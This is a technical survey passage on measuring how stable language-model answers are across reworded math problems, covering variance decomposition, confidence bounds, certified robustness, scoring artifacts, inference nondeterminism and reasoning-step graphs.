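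The total also equals $\bar{Y}(1-\bar{Y})$, since the pooled answers are all ones and zeros. The within-item part is half the probability that two variants of the same problem, drawn at random with replacement, give different results. Romanou and colleagues divide this part by the total and call the result *brittleness*. To score a model on several benchmarks, they sum the within-item parts and the totals separately, then divide the first sum by the second.

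Suppose model G gets item A right in 4 of 4 variants and item B right in 2 of 4, for an accuracy of 75%. Its total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The item means are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from the overall mean, so the variance between items is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within items is 0 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, which averages 0.125. Brittleness, the share of the total variance that comes from the variants, is therefore 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

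Model H gets three items right in every variant and a fourth wrong in every variant. Its total variance is also 0.1875, but its score on each item never varies, so its brittleness is zero. For Model F in the first table, within-item variance is 0.125 of the total 0.16, or 78%.

Brittleness can be misleading when a model is nearly always right. Suppose a model answers four variants of each of 100 problems and makes one error in the 400 answers. Its total variance is about 0.0025, of which 0.0019 is within items, so its brittleness is 75%. That is higher than Model G's, although Model G is wrong a quarter of the time. The ratio measures how errors are distributed but not how common they are, so a report also needs to include the accuracy or the within-item variance.

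The full derivation has a third term for run-to-run variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the within-item part includes this variation, and they treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

### What a run of correct answers can establish

Suppose a model correctly answers twenty independently drawn variants of Maya's muffin problem. It may still fail on others. If its true failure rate were 13.9%, it would get twenty in a row right with probability $0.861^{20}$, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 13.9%. After $n$ correct answers and no errors, the bound is

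$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row. After 20 correct answers it is 13.9%, and a wrong answer on the twenty-first variant would raise it to 20.7%.

This is a one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the interval to harmful outputs and notes that the lower bound is trivially zero when a sample contains no failures. The twenty correct answers are likewise consistent with a failure rate of zero.

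The bound holds only for the distribution that the variants came from. A bound calculated from twenty variants with new names is not reliable for rewordings, and one calculated from twenty GPT-4o paraphrases applies only to paraphrases that GPT-4o writes with the same prompt and settings. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts. A Lumos program draws independent prompts from that distribution, checks the model's responses and calculates an interval for the probability of the desired behaviour.

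Independence is easy to lose when a sample covers a whole benchmark. If researchers choose $n$ anchors at random and draw $K$ variants of each, the variance of their accuracy estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\text{variance between items}}{n} + \frac{\text{variance within items}}{nK}.$$

Adding variants reduces only the second term. If a model behaves like Model H on a benchmark, 100 anchors with ten variants each give a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, the same as with one variant each. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would wrongly give 1.4 points. Extra variants provide more information about each neighbourhood, but learning how the model does on other problems requires more anchors.

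### Searching for the worst variant

A model can have a low failure rate and still always fail on a particular variant. The template for Maya's problem has about 40,000 variants. If the model fails on only one of them, a random sample of 299 has less than a 1% chance of including it. Even if the model fails whenever the baker has one particular name out of the 20, a random sample of 20 variants will miss that name 36% of the time.

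An adversarial search looks for failures directly, often using the model's earlier responses to choose which variant to try next. One failure on a valid variant proves that the neighbourhood contains an error. However, the search can't estimate how common errors are, because it favours variants that are likely to cause them. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that there are no errors, since a better search might have found one.

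### What formal certification covers

A formal certificate guarantees that the answer won't change anywhere in a defined region, including on variants nobody has tried. One way to get one is to analyse the calculations inside the network. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this is impractical for modern language models, because the methods don't scale, give imprecise results and need access to weights that many companies keep private.

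Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues used for images, needs only the model's outputs. It adds random noise to an input many times, asks the classifier for a label each time and takes the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a large enough majority can't be overturned. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the radius within which the majority label stays the same as

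$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ is a lower bound on the leading label's probability, $p_2$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The certificate applies to the majority vote, so a single answer from the original classifier could still change. Because the probabilities are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), it requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, which is impractical for large models.

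Small numbers can't be added to words, so text versions need another kind of noise. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens at random, at a rate that depends on the length of the text. Two texts that differ by a few edits often become identical after such deletions, so their majority votes must be similar. This allows certificates against inserted, deleted and substituted tokens, even though the noise only deletes tokens. The method is for classification, such as deciding whether a news article is about politics or sport.

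Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) extend smoothing to math word problems in *CluCERT*, and believe they are the first to do so. Their method shortens a problem to its most informative words, then creates versions of it by keeping a random selection of those words and replacing the rest with similar ones. It groups the versions by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group, to remove versions whose meaning seems to have changed. The model answers the remaining versions, and the method takes the most common answer.

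The certificate depends on how likely the random selection is to include a word that someone has changed. If a text has $n$ words, the method keeps $s$ of them and an attacker changes $d$, that probability is

$$\Delta_d = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

The winning answer is safe if its lead over every other answer exceeds $2\gamma\Delta_d$, where $\gamma$ is the highest probability that the model's answer changes when the selection includes a changed word. Suppose $n = 20$ and $s = 4$, and the winner has at least 90% of the vote and the runner-up at most 10%. With the cautious choice of $\gamma = 1$, the lead of at least 0.8 exceeds $2\Delta_2 = 0.74$ but not $2\Delta_3 = 1.02$, so the certificate covers any two changed words.

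Wang and colleagues report an average certified radius of 1.16 words on GSM8K with ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, compared with 0.80 and 0.92 for two earlier methods. These figures are not strict guarantees. Calculating $\gamma$ exactly would require checking every possible change, so the researchers instead set it roughly equal to the winning answer's probability, which assumes independence. This choice can change the result: if the vote in the example above is 65% to 35%, $\gamma = 1$ certifies no changes, while $\gamma = 0.65$ certifies one word. The proof also assumes that the replacement for a hidden word depends only on the visible words, but looking up a synonym requires knowing the hidden word.

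A more basic problem is that the theorem covers *any* changed word, not only synonyms. A radius of 1 on Maya's problem would mean that the vote stays at 9 even when "sells 15" becomes "sells 16" and the correct answer becomes 8. A model that reasons correctly shouldn't be robust in this way. A useful certificate for word problems would have to cover only changes that preserve the answer, or require the answer to change correctly with the problem.

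Attacks can still succeed when certificates cover only a small radius. In a separate test on short film-review sentences, Wang and colleagues applied their defence to Vicuna, an open model, and attacked it with TextBugger, a program that makes small edits to text to cause misclassification. The attack succeeded 41.3% of the time.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable when there are so many possible prompts, so practical certificates should bound the probability of failure instead of ruling out every error. Researchers have issued such certificates for reading comprehension, fairness and safety in long conversations. *Lumos* reports with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts from a specified adversarial distribution. The same approach could bound how often a model fails on rewordings of Maya's problem,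 but it couldn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular rewording.

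## How much of the measured instability comes from scoring and chance?

A stable model can look unstable if the scorer marks a right answer wrong on one version of a problem, or if the model answers differently when the same prompt is run again. In either case, the variant did not cause the change in score.

### Flips that the scorer creates

Suppose a model answers Maya's problem with "She has 9 muffins left" and the reworded version with "She has 9 left out of 24". A program that takes the last number in a response as the answer reads 9 the first time and 24 the second, so it records a flip even though the model was right both times.

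The best evidence that such errors explain much of the reported instability comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They tested seven models on six benchmarks and presented each question in 12 prompt templates. A prompt template is the text around a question, made up of the instruction, the option labels and the request for an answer. For example, one template has lettered options and requests a reply in the form "Option [choice]", while another has numbered options and ends with "I select:".

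The usual way to score a multiple-choice question is to calculate how probable each option is as the next piece of text and count the most probable one as the model's choice. This *log-likelihood scoring* can go wrong when the template leads the model toward another answer format. If a model is about to write "I have chosen option C", a bare "C" and a bare "A" both have tiny probabilities, and which is larger may have little to do with the answer it would have written. Hua and colleagues compared this method with using Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which checks whether the model's written response matches the reference answer.

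On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science benchmark, the measured instability depended heavily on the scorer. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent with the judge. The average rank correlation between two templates (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation) rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

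MATH serves as a control because its scorer already simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so a correct answer in an unexpected form still counts. The two methods agreed on MATH, with a rank correlation of 0.96 under each. The improvement also appears in older models, so newer models being steadier doesn't fully explain it. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018.

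The judge is also imperfect. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge answers had a standard deviation of 0.020 across templates when the model judged them itself, but 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, using the judge raised the four open models' rank correlation only from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended heavily on the template. Even so, the results are strong evidence that large swings in multiple-choice accuracy between templates come mostly from faulty scoring.

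### Steady averages, changing items

Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers, and the results were less reassuring. For each benchmark, three students judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

Both findings can be true at once. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which a model is always right on 830, always wrong on 30 and right half the time on the other 140, independently for each question and template. Nearly all of those 140 will show at least one right and one wrong answer over 12 templates, so correctness is constant for 86% of the questions. Yet the model's accuracy averages 90% with a standard deviation of only

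$$\frac{\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{1000} \approx 0.006.$$

This is close to Gemma-2's result on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.005. Even if 400 of the 1,000 questions behaved like coin tosses, the standard deviation would be only 0.01. A steady average accuracy therefore rules out only a template that harms many questions at once.

The human marks probably overstate the instability somewhat. If the annotators mislabelled 1% of answers at random, about 11% of perfectly stable questions would appear to change at least once in 12 answers. The MATH prompts also included solved examples, which Hua and colleagues changed along with the template. Some of the 12 prompts differ only in these examples. They also ran each template only once, so their data can't separate the effect of changing the template from the variation between runs of the same template.

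*Flaw or Artifact?* is also limited as a test of local stability because its templates changed only the instructions. Maya's problem would contain exactly the same sentences in every template. A model could be unaffected by these changes and still go wrong when "She sells 15 muffins" becomes "Customers bought 15". The study's steady averages therefore don't contradict the losses that Navarro Carranza found after paraphrasing the questions themselves.

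### Flips by chance alone

A model that answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time has a 10% flip rate even when the prompt doesn't change. If we run it twice and treat the first run as the anchor and the second as the variant, it is right both times in 81% of cases and wrong both times in 1%. It goes from right to wrong (a flip) in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases, and from wrong to right (a reverse flip) in another 9%. The flip rate defined earlier counts only cases in which the anchor was right, so it is 9% / 90% = 10%.

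Selecting problems by their first result can make chance look like a drop in accuracy. Researchers might keep only the anchors a model solved, since only those can flip from correct to wrong. The model's initial accuracy on those anchors is then 100% by construction. If it has a 90% chance of solving each one, a rerun scores 90% on average, and accuracy appears to fall by ten points. Without the selection, flips in both directions cancel on average and the expected drop is zero.

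A surplus of flips over reverse flips is thus better evidence of a real effect than the number of flips. In Kutakh's comparison, chain of thought produced 18 flips and 5 reverse flips. If each of those 23 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the pairs share an anchor. But a variant can have real effects without producing a surplus, if it makes some problems harder for the model and others easier. Detecting those effects requires repeated runs.

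### Separating variants from reruns

The within-item variance introduced earlier mixes two things when each version runs only once. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model is right on variant $j$ of problem $i$, and let $\bar{p}_i$ be the average of these probabilities over the problem's $K$ variants. Then

$$\bar{p}_i(1-\bar{p}_i) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j (p_{ij}-\bar{p}_i)^2}_{\text{due to variants}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}_{\text{due to repeated runs}}.$$

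Here are three invented models, each with an average probability of 0.75 on the same four variants.

| Model | Probability of being right on each variant | Due to variants | Due to repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| S | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1025 | 0.085 |

The changes don't affect Model P's accuracy, while Model Q always gets one of the four variants wrong and the other three right. With one run per variant, Model P also gets three of the four right 42% of the time, so the same row of results can come from chance or from a fixed weakness.

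Repeating each version resolves this. Suppose a model is right with probability $p_1$ on the anchor and $p_2$ on a variant. If $D_{\text{between}}$ is the probability that one run of each gives different results, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the probability that two runs of the same version do (averaged over the two versions), then

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

For example, if a rewording lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, one run of each version gives different results 42% of the time. Two runs of the same version differ 18% of the time on the anchor and 48% on the rewording, an average of 33%. The excess is 9 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.3 drop in probability. Reruns alone would produce most of the observed disagreement, even though the rewording does serious harm.

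A study that separates the two sources could run as follows:

1. Fix the model version, the temperature, the instructions and the scorer.
2. Submit the anchor and every variant at least twice, in shuffled order, so that a temporary change at the provider doesn't coincide with one kind of variant.
3. Subtract the disagreement within versions from the disagreement between them, and average over problems.
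4. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole problems, not single answers.

Two runs per version are enough to estimate an average over many problems, but not to support a claim about one problem. In the example above, the estimated gap of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.18 with ten runs of each version and 0.10 with thirty.

### How much variation reruns produce

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured run-to-run variation directly by repeating each configuration 30 times with the input unchanged. Its six tasks include arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnet writing. One set of experiments compared ten reasoning strategies on a single model, GPT-4.1 Nano. These strategies are procedures for obtaining an answer, such as a plain chain of thought or a search through many partial solutions. In the other set, 12 models answered the same prompts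 directly.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs. A researcher who ran each strategy once would have had a 23% chance of seeing the better one tie or lose. Among the models, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of runs. The small test sets, with 50 to 109 questions per task, contribute to this instability. If chance affects each question independently, it alone can give a score on 100 questions a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points.

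Potatmitis and colleagues also split up the variance in the results for individual questions. Differences between runs explained only 1.2% of it in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, which suggests that few runs were good or bad as a whole. About a quarter of the variance (24.8% and 26.7%) remained after the analysis accounted for the task, the system, the question, each system's typical result on each question and the number of tokens used. This remainder is presumably mostly run-to-run variation, since little else differs between repeated runs of one system on one question. It affects questions separately and largely cancels in the total, much as in the invented benchmark of 1,000 questions.

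The total in that analysis includes differences between tasks and between systems, so the quarter can't be compared directly with the brittleness Romanou and colleagues calculate for a single model. It still suggests that their upper bound could be well above the true effect of the edits. According to Potatmitis and colleagues, Haase and colleagues (2026) have separated variation due to prompts from variation within a model, but for creative writing, not reasoning.

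Better scoring did not reduce the variation between reruns. When Potatmitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the programs that extract answers, average scores rose but the confidence intervals stayed about as wide. This is compatible with what Hua and colleagues found, because a program that can't read a certain format fails on it in every run, which lowers all 30 scores alike. Such failures make scores vary only when the format varies, as it does from one template to the next.

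Scoring did matter in strategies that use a model to rate partial solutions during the search. When the researchers replaced those ratings with perfect ones in Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four given numbers, the average score rose and the scores varied less between runs. Potatmitis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured noise may also come from o3-mini, which marks the final answers in one of the six tasks.

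The number of runs needed depends on how precise the score must be. The typical 95% interval for a score was about 5 percentage points wide after three runs, 2 to 3 points after ten and just under 2 after thirty.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove chance

Results still vary between reruns with greedy decoding, at temperature 0. *ReasonBENCH* compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found roughly as much spread at 0 as at 0.7. Some strategies make random choices that the temperature doesn't control, but plain model calls can vary as well.

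One cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* using BF16, a common 16-bit number format that has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 doesn't change that.

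Rounding would not make results vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) therefore calls rounding an incomplete explanation and points to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Because the number of requests varies, the same prompt can lead to slightly different arithmetic a minute later. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same model, prompt and software also give different greedy outputs on different graphics processors.

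A difference in the last digit changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model under one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose it instead, and the rest of the chain of thought followed from that word. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 the other.

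Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH). FP32 is a more precise 32-bit format.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
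|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of thought, so near-ties have more chances to occur and more subsequent text to affect. All four models are small, so the figures may not apply to larger ones. The 9.15 points also amount to fewer than three problems, and part of the contrast with MATH500 comes from the difference in size between the two sets.

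Exact reproducibility is possible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running models, that keeps results independent of the batch. This mode reduces performance by about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. Most users of commercial models can't choose such a mode. The same uncertainty affects scoring when the scorer is a model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that people who use models as judges rely on greedy decoding being reproducible.

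Even perfect reproducibility would not separate chance from sensitivity to variants. If "have" scores 0.01 points higher than "know", deterministic software will choose "have" every time on that prompt. An extra space in the problem may shift the scores just enough that it chooses "know" every time instead. Under the repeated-run design, there would then be no variation between runs, and the whole change would be attributed to the extra space. That attribution is correct for this prompt on this machine, but the extra space has no general tendency to cause errors. Sampling at a temperature above 0 reveals the near-tie, because both words then appear often on both versions. Yuan and colleagues recommend such sampling for a different reason, to obtain error bars, and advise FP32 for anyone limited to a single greedy run.

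### Agreement across reruns can hide fragility

Consistent answers across reruns can also make a model look more stable than it is, because the answers may still change when the context does. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 runs at temperature 0.7. When each question was preceded by a conversation in which other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

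A unanimous and fabricated consensus is strong pressure, so that result doesn't show that mild changes have such an effect. The main experiments include a gentler test, with a single piece of interference from a simulated peer. They also introduce a score that predicts which facts will survive it. For each question, the researchers wrote about eight related questions on the correct answer. The score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

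$$S = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{k=1}^{m} \hat{p}_k\right)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of runs in which the model answers the original question correctly and $\hat{p}_k$ is the share for related question $k$. These related questions are not variants in the sense used so far, because they ask about different facts. For example, one model always named Belfast, Maine, as the starting point of a railway in Waldo County, but answered no when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. Given a passage that placed another town in the county, it switched to that town.

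The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percent, after a single piece of peer interference. Among consistently answered questions, it compares the 35% with the lowest scores to the 35% with the highest.

| Model | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 25.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 28.3 | 18.7 |

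Selection by first result can't explain these losses, because accuracy on the same questions stayed at 99% or more without interference. As with Model Q, the variance from repeated runs is close to zero and the variance from the change of context is large. The score may partly measure familiarity, since the facts with high scores tend to be better known and easier. Asking Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to reconsider also recovered some of the lost answers, shrinking the drop for its low-scoring questions from 28.8% to 16.0%.

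Xu and colleagues left out questions that take several steps of reasoning. For logic and mathematics, *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* looks for instability even when a model's answers agree. It samples several solutions to a problem, has the same model compare them in pairs, and ranks them by the results. Across five models and eight benchmarks, accuracy was lower when the rankings changed from one trial to the next. Combining the rankings with the usual measure of how much the answers differ identified unreliable reasoning better than that measure alone. On factual questions, the rankings were almost uninformative.

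## Can the correct region around one problem be drawn as a graph of reasoning steps?

If a model solves four of five versions of Maya's muffin problem, its 80% success rate doesn't show whether the error on the fifth was in the multiplication, the subtraction or the reading of the question. One method in Yang's TRUE framework (February 2026, revised in June) is meant to locate such errors. It collects the steps a model writes across a neighbourhood and merges them into a *step graph*. Each node is a reasoning step, and each edge is an arrow showing that one step depends on another.

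### Building the graph

The procedure has six stages:

1. Choose an anchor.
2. Have a language model vary its parameters, entities and conditions without changing the overall solution. (Adjusted conditions need particular care, because they can add a step.)
3. Recompute the correct answer to each variant. In the first version of the paper, the reference solutions follow the anchor's known solution procedure, and calculators and similar tools verify them.
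4. Have the model solve the anchor and every variant, and record its steps.
5. Check each step in two ways. A language model compares it with the reference solution, and a separate "blind" executor tries to carry it out without seeing the problem.
6. Merge the steps that match, and connect each one to the steps it depends on. The result is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

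The blind executor works from a list of operations that must not include intermediate results or the final answer. For Maya's problem, the list could be "total = 4 × 6; remaining = total − 15", from which the executor gets 9. It could not carry out "find the total and take away what she sold", because the numbers are missing. GPT-4o-mini reads the steps, and conventional programs such as arithmetic solvers make sure the operations are done correctly. This division should keep the executor from filling gaps with its own knowledge.

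Yang, Lian and Li (2025), in *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had already built such graphs from several solutions to one unchanged problem. A language model merges similar steps, and each merged step keeps the dependencies of all the steps it combines. Each node's weight is an estimated probability that the step succeeds. If two alternative routes lead to a step and succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. The method multiplies this chance by the step's own weight. In TRUE, the weights come from results on the variants.

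### Weighing a step

The weight of step $i$ is

$$W_i = C_i \times R_i, \qquad R_i = \frac{n_i^{\text{exec}}}{|N(x)|}.$$

$C_i$ is 1 if the language model judges the step correct and 0 if not. $R_i$ is the share of versions in which the step executes successfully, and the neighbourhood $N(x)$ includes the anchor. Here is an invented example with an anchor and four variants:

| Version | Steps the model wrote | Correct answer |
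|---|---|---|
| 4 trays of 6 muffins, sells 15 (anchor) | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 15 = 9 | 9 |
| 7 trays of 8 muffins, sells 19 | 7 × 8 = 56, 56 − 19 = 37 | 37 |
| 5 boxes of 12 pens, sells 38 | 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 38 = 22 | 22 |
| 3 trays of 7 muffins, gives away 20 | 3 × 7 = 21, 21 − 20 = 1 | 1 |
| 8 trays of 9 muffins, customers buy 25 | 8 × 9 = 72, 72 + 25 = 97 | 47 |

The multiplication is correct and executes in all five versions, so its weight is 1. The subtraction is correct but executes in four of the five, so its weight is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The addition executes only in the last version, so its $R$ is 0.2, but it is the wrong operation, so $C = 0$ and its weight is 0. In the graph, arrows lead from the multiplication to both the subtraction and the addition, showing that the model always finds the total but sometimes uses the wrong operation next.

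Five versions are very few for estimating a weight. Even if they were independent, four successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate from 28% to 99%.

A reliable step can also get a low weight. Maya's 15 muffins are two full trays and 3 more, so she has two trays less 3, or 2 × 6 − 3 = 9. Suppose a model solves all five versions but uses this method on only one of them. If a step counts as executed only where the model wrote it, the usual subtraction again gets a weight of 0.8 and the unusual one gets 0.2, although the model made no mistakes. Reporting how often each step appeared, as well as how often it worked, would distinguish rarely used steps from unreliable ones.

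The unusual method could fare even worse if the judge doesn't recognise it, since $C = 0$ removes a step's weight entirely. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested how well three open models judge worked solutions to linear equations. Some solutions took an unusual but valid route, such as doubling both sides of 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5 before collecting terms. The models accepted 92% to 98% of valid solutions in the standard form, but rejected 76% to 85% of the valid unusual ones. These models are fairly small and had no reference solution, so the rates don't carry over to TRUE. However, a reference solution might not help if it contains only the standard method.

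Models also have trouble finding where a solution first goes wrong. On a set of Mazdarani and Toxtli's unusual solutions that included some with errors, models correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, only 14% to 24% of the time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have difficulty even when they can see a reference solution. Models were especially misled by errors that came from misunderstanding the question, which they placed much later than they occurred. In the muffin example, a judge might mark the last calculation as the first error when the solver had earlier misread "customers buy" as a delivery.

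### What blind execution can establish

Yang also tested blind execution without variants on 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. The table gives percentages averaged over four ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini. CRUXEval tests reasoning about short programs, and BBH is a collection of difficult tasks, many of them logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Blind executor's accuracy | Share of the model's correct answers recovered |
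|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 92.1 | 98.1 |
| MATH | 75.6 | 72.5 | 95.4 |
| CRUXEval | 44.9 | 43.5 | 94.9 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 61.9 | 85.8 |
| BBH | 67.6 | 49.3 | 68.2 |
| HotpotQA | 24.0 | 10.5 | 38.5 |

Steps in arithmetic and code usually contain everything the executor needs, but on HotpotQA a list of operations tends to leave out the facts the answer depends on.

The BBH average combines very different results from different prompts. The executor recovered 95.8% of correct answers when the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, but only 45.7% when the model first made a plan and then followed it. The model's own accuracy was almost the same with both prompts, at 71.5% and 70.0%. So whether a step executes depends partly on how fully the model writes it down, and a low $R$ could be due to terse writing instead of faulty reasoning.

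Successful execution shows that the written steps are enough to reach the answer, but the model may not have used them. The steps could also be wrong, since the faulty 15 − 6 method from earlier would pass on the anchor. Executing the steps across a neighbourhood can expose such a method.

### Does the graph help predict success?

To test the graphs, Yang formed five clusters of 10 to 20 similar problems from MATH and five from MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models saw in training. A language model helped with the grouping, and the first version of the paper also mentions manual selection. For each cluster, Yang built a graph from variants of one anchor problem. A separate language model then received a problem from the cluster, the graph and a chain of thought, and predicted the probability of success.

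The baseline had the same computing budget but no variants. It used repeated solutions to the anchor, arranged in a similar graph-like form. Cross-entropy measures the loss from inaccurate forecasts:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A forecast of 90% costs 0.11 if the model succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. Lower losses are better.

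| Cluster | Success on variants (%) | Success on test problems (%) | Loss with graph | Loss with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH** | | | | |
| Prealgebra | 50.0 | 87.5 | 1.05 | 11.51 |
| Number theory | 83.3 | 75.0 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Intermediate algebra | 33.3 | 50.0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Counting and probability | 50.0 | 75.0 | 1.72 | 8.69 |
| Precalculus | 16.7 | 37.5 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Average | 46.7 | 65.0 | 0.85 | 4.63 |
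| **MMLU-CF** | | | | |
| Classification and rules | 83.3 | 65.0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Health and medicine | 100.0 | 80.0 | 0.53 | 4.51 |
| History and politics | 66.6 | 75.0 | 0.67 | 4.51 |
| Science and technology | 83.3 | 65.0 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Economics and finance | 100.0 | 40.0 | 1.69 | 13.82 |
| Average | 86.6 | 65.0 | 0.97 | 4.90 |

Yang concludes that the graph substantially improves the forecasts. The averages support this only against a very poor baseline, and a few near-certain wrong forecasts probably account for most of the baseline's loss. This is an inference from the published figures, but they fit it closely. Software often replaces a probability of zero with a tiny number such as $10^{-10}$, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. A forecast that is certain and wrong then has a loss of 23.03. In economics, 60% of the test problems ended in failure, and 0.6 × 23.03 = 13.82,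 so the baseline seems to have forecast certain success on every problem in the cluster. The prealgebra loss, 11.51, is half of 23.03, as it would be if half the forecasts were certain and wrong.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found overconfidence when it asked models to forecast their success on 100 programming tasks. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a 99% chance of success on average, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Showing a forecaster repeated solutions to a single anchor may encourage the same mistake, since the model might solve that problem every time. Including variants could give the forecaster some reason for doubt.

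Limiting the baseline's forecasts to between 10% and 90% would be much simpler than using the graph and would work about as well. In economics, the baseline's loss would have been 1.42, lower than the graph's 1.69. In prealgebra, its loss would have fallen to about 1.20, close to the graph's 1.05.

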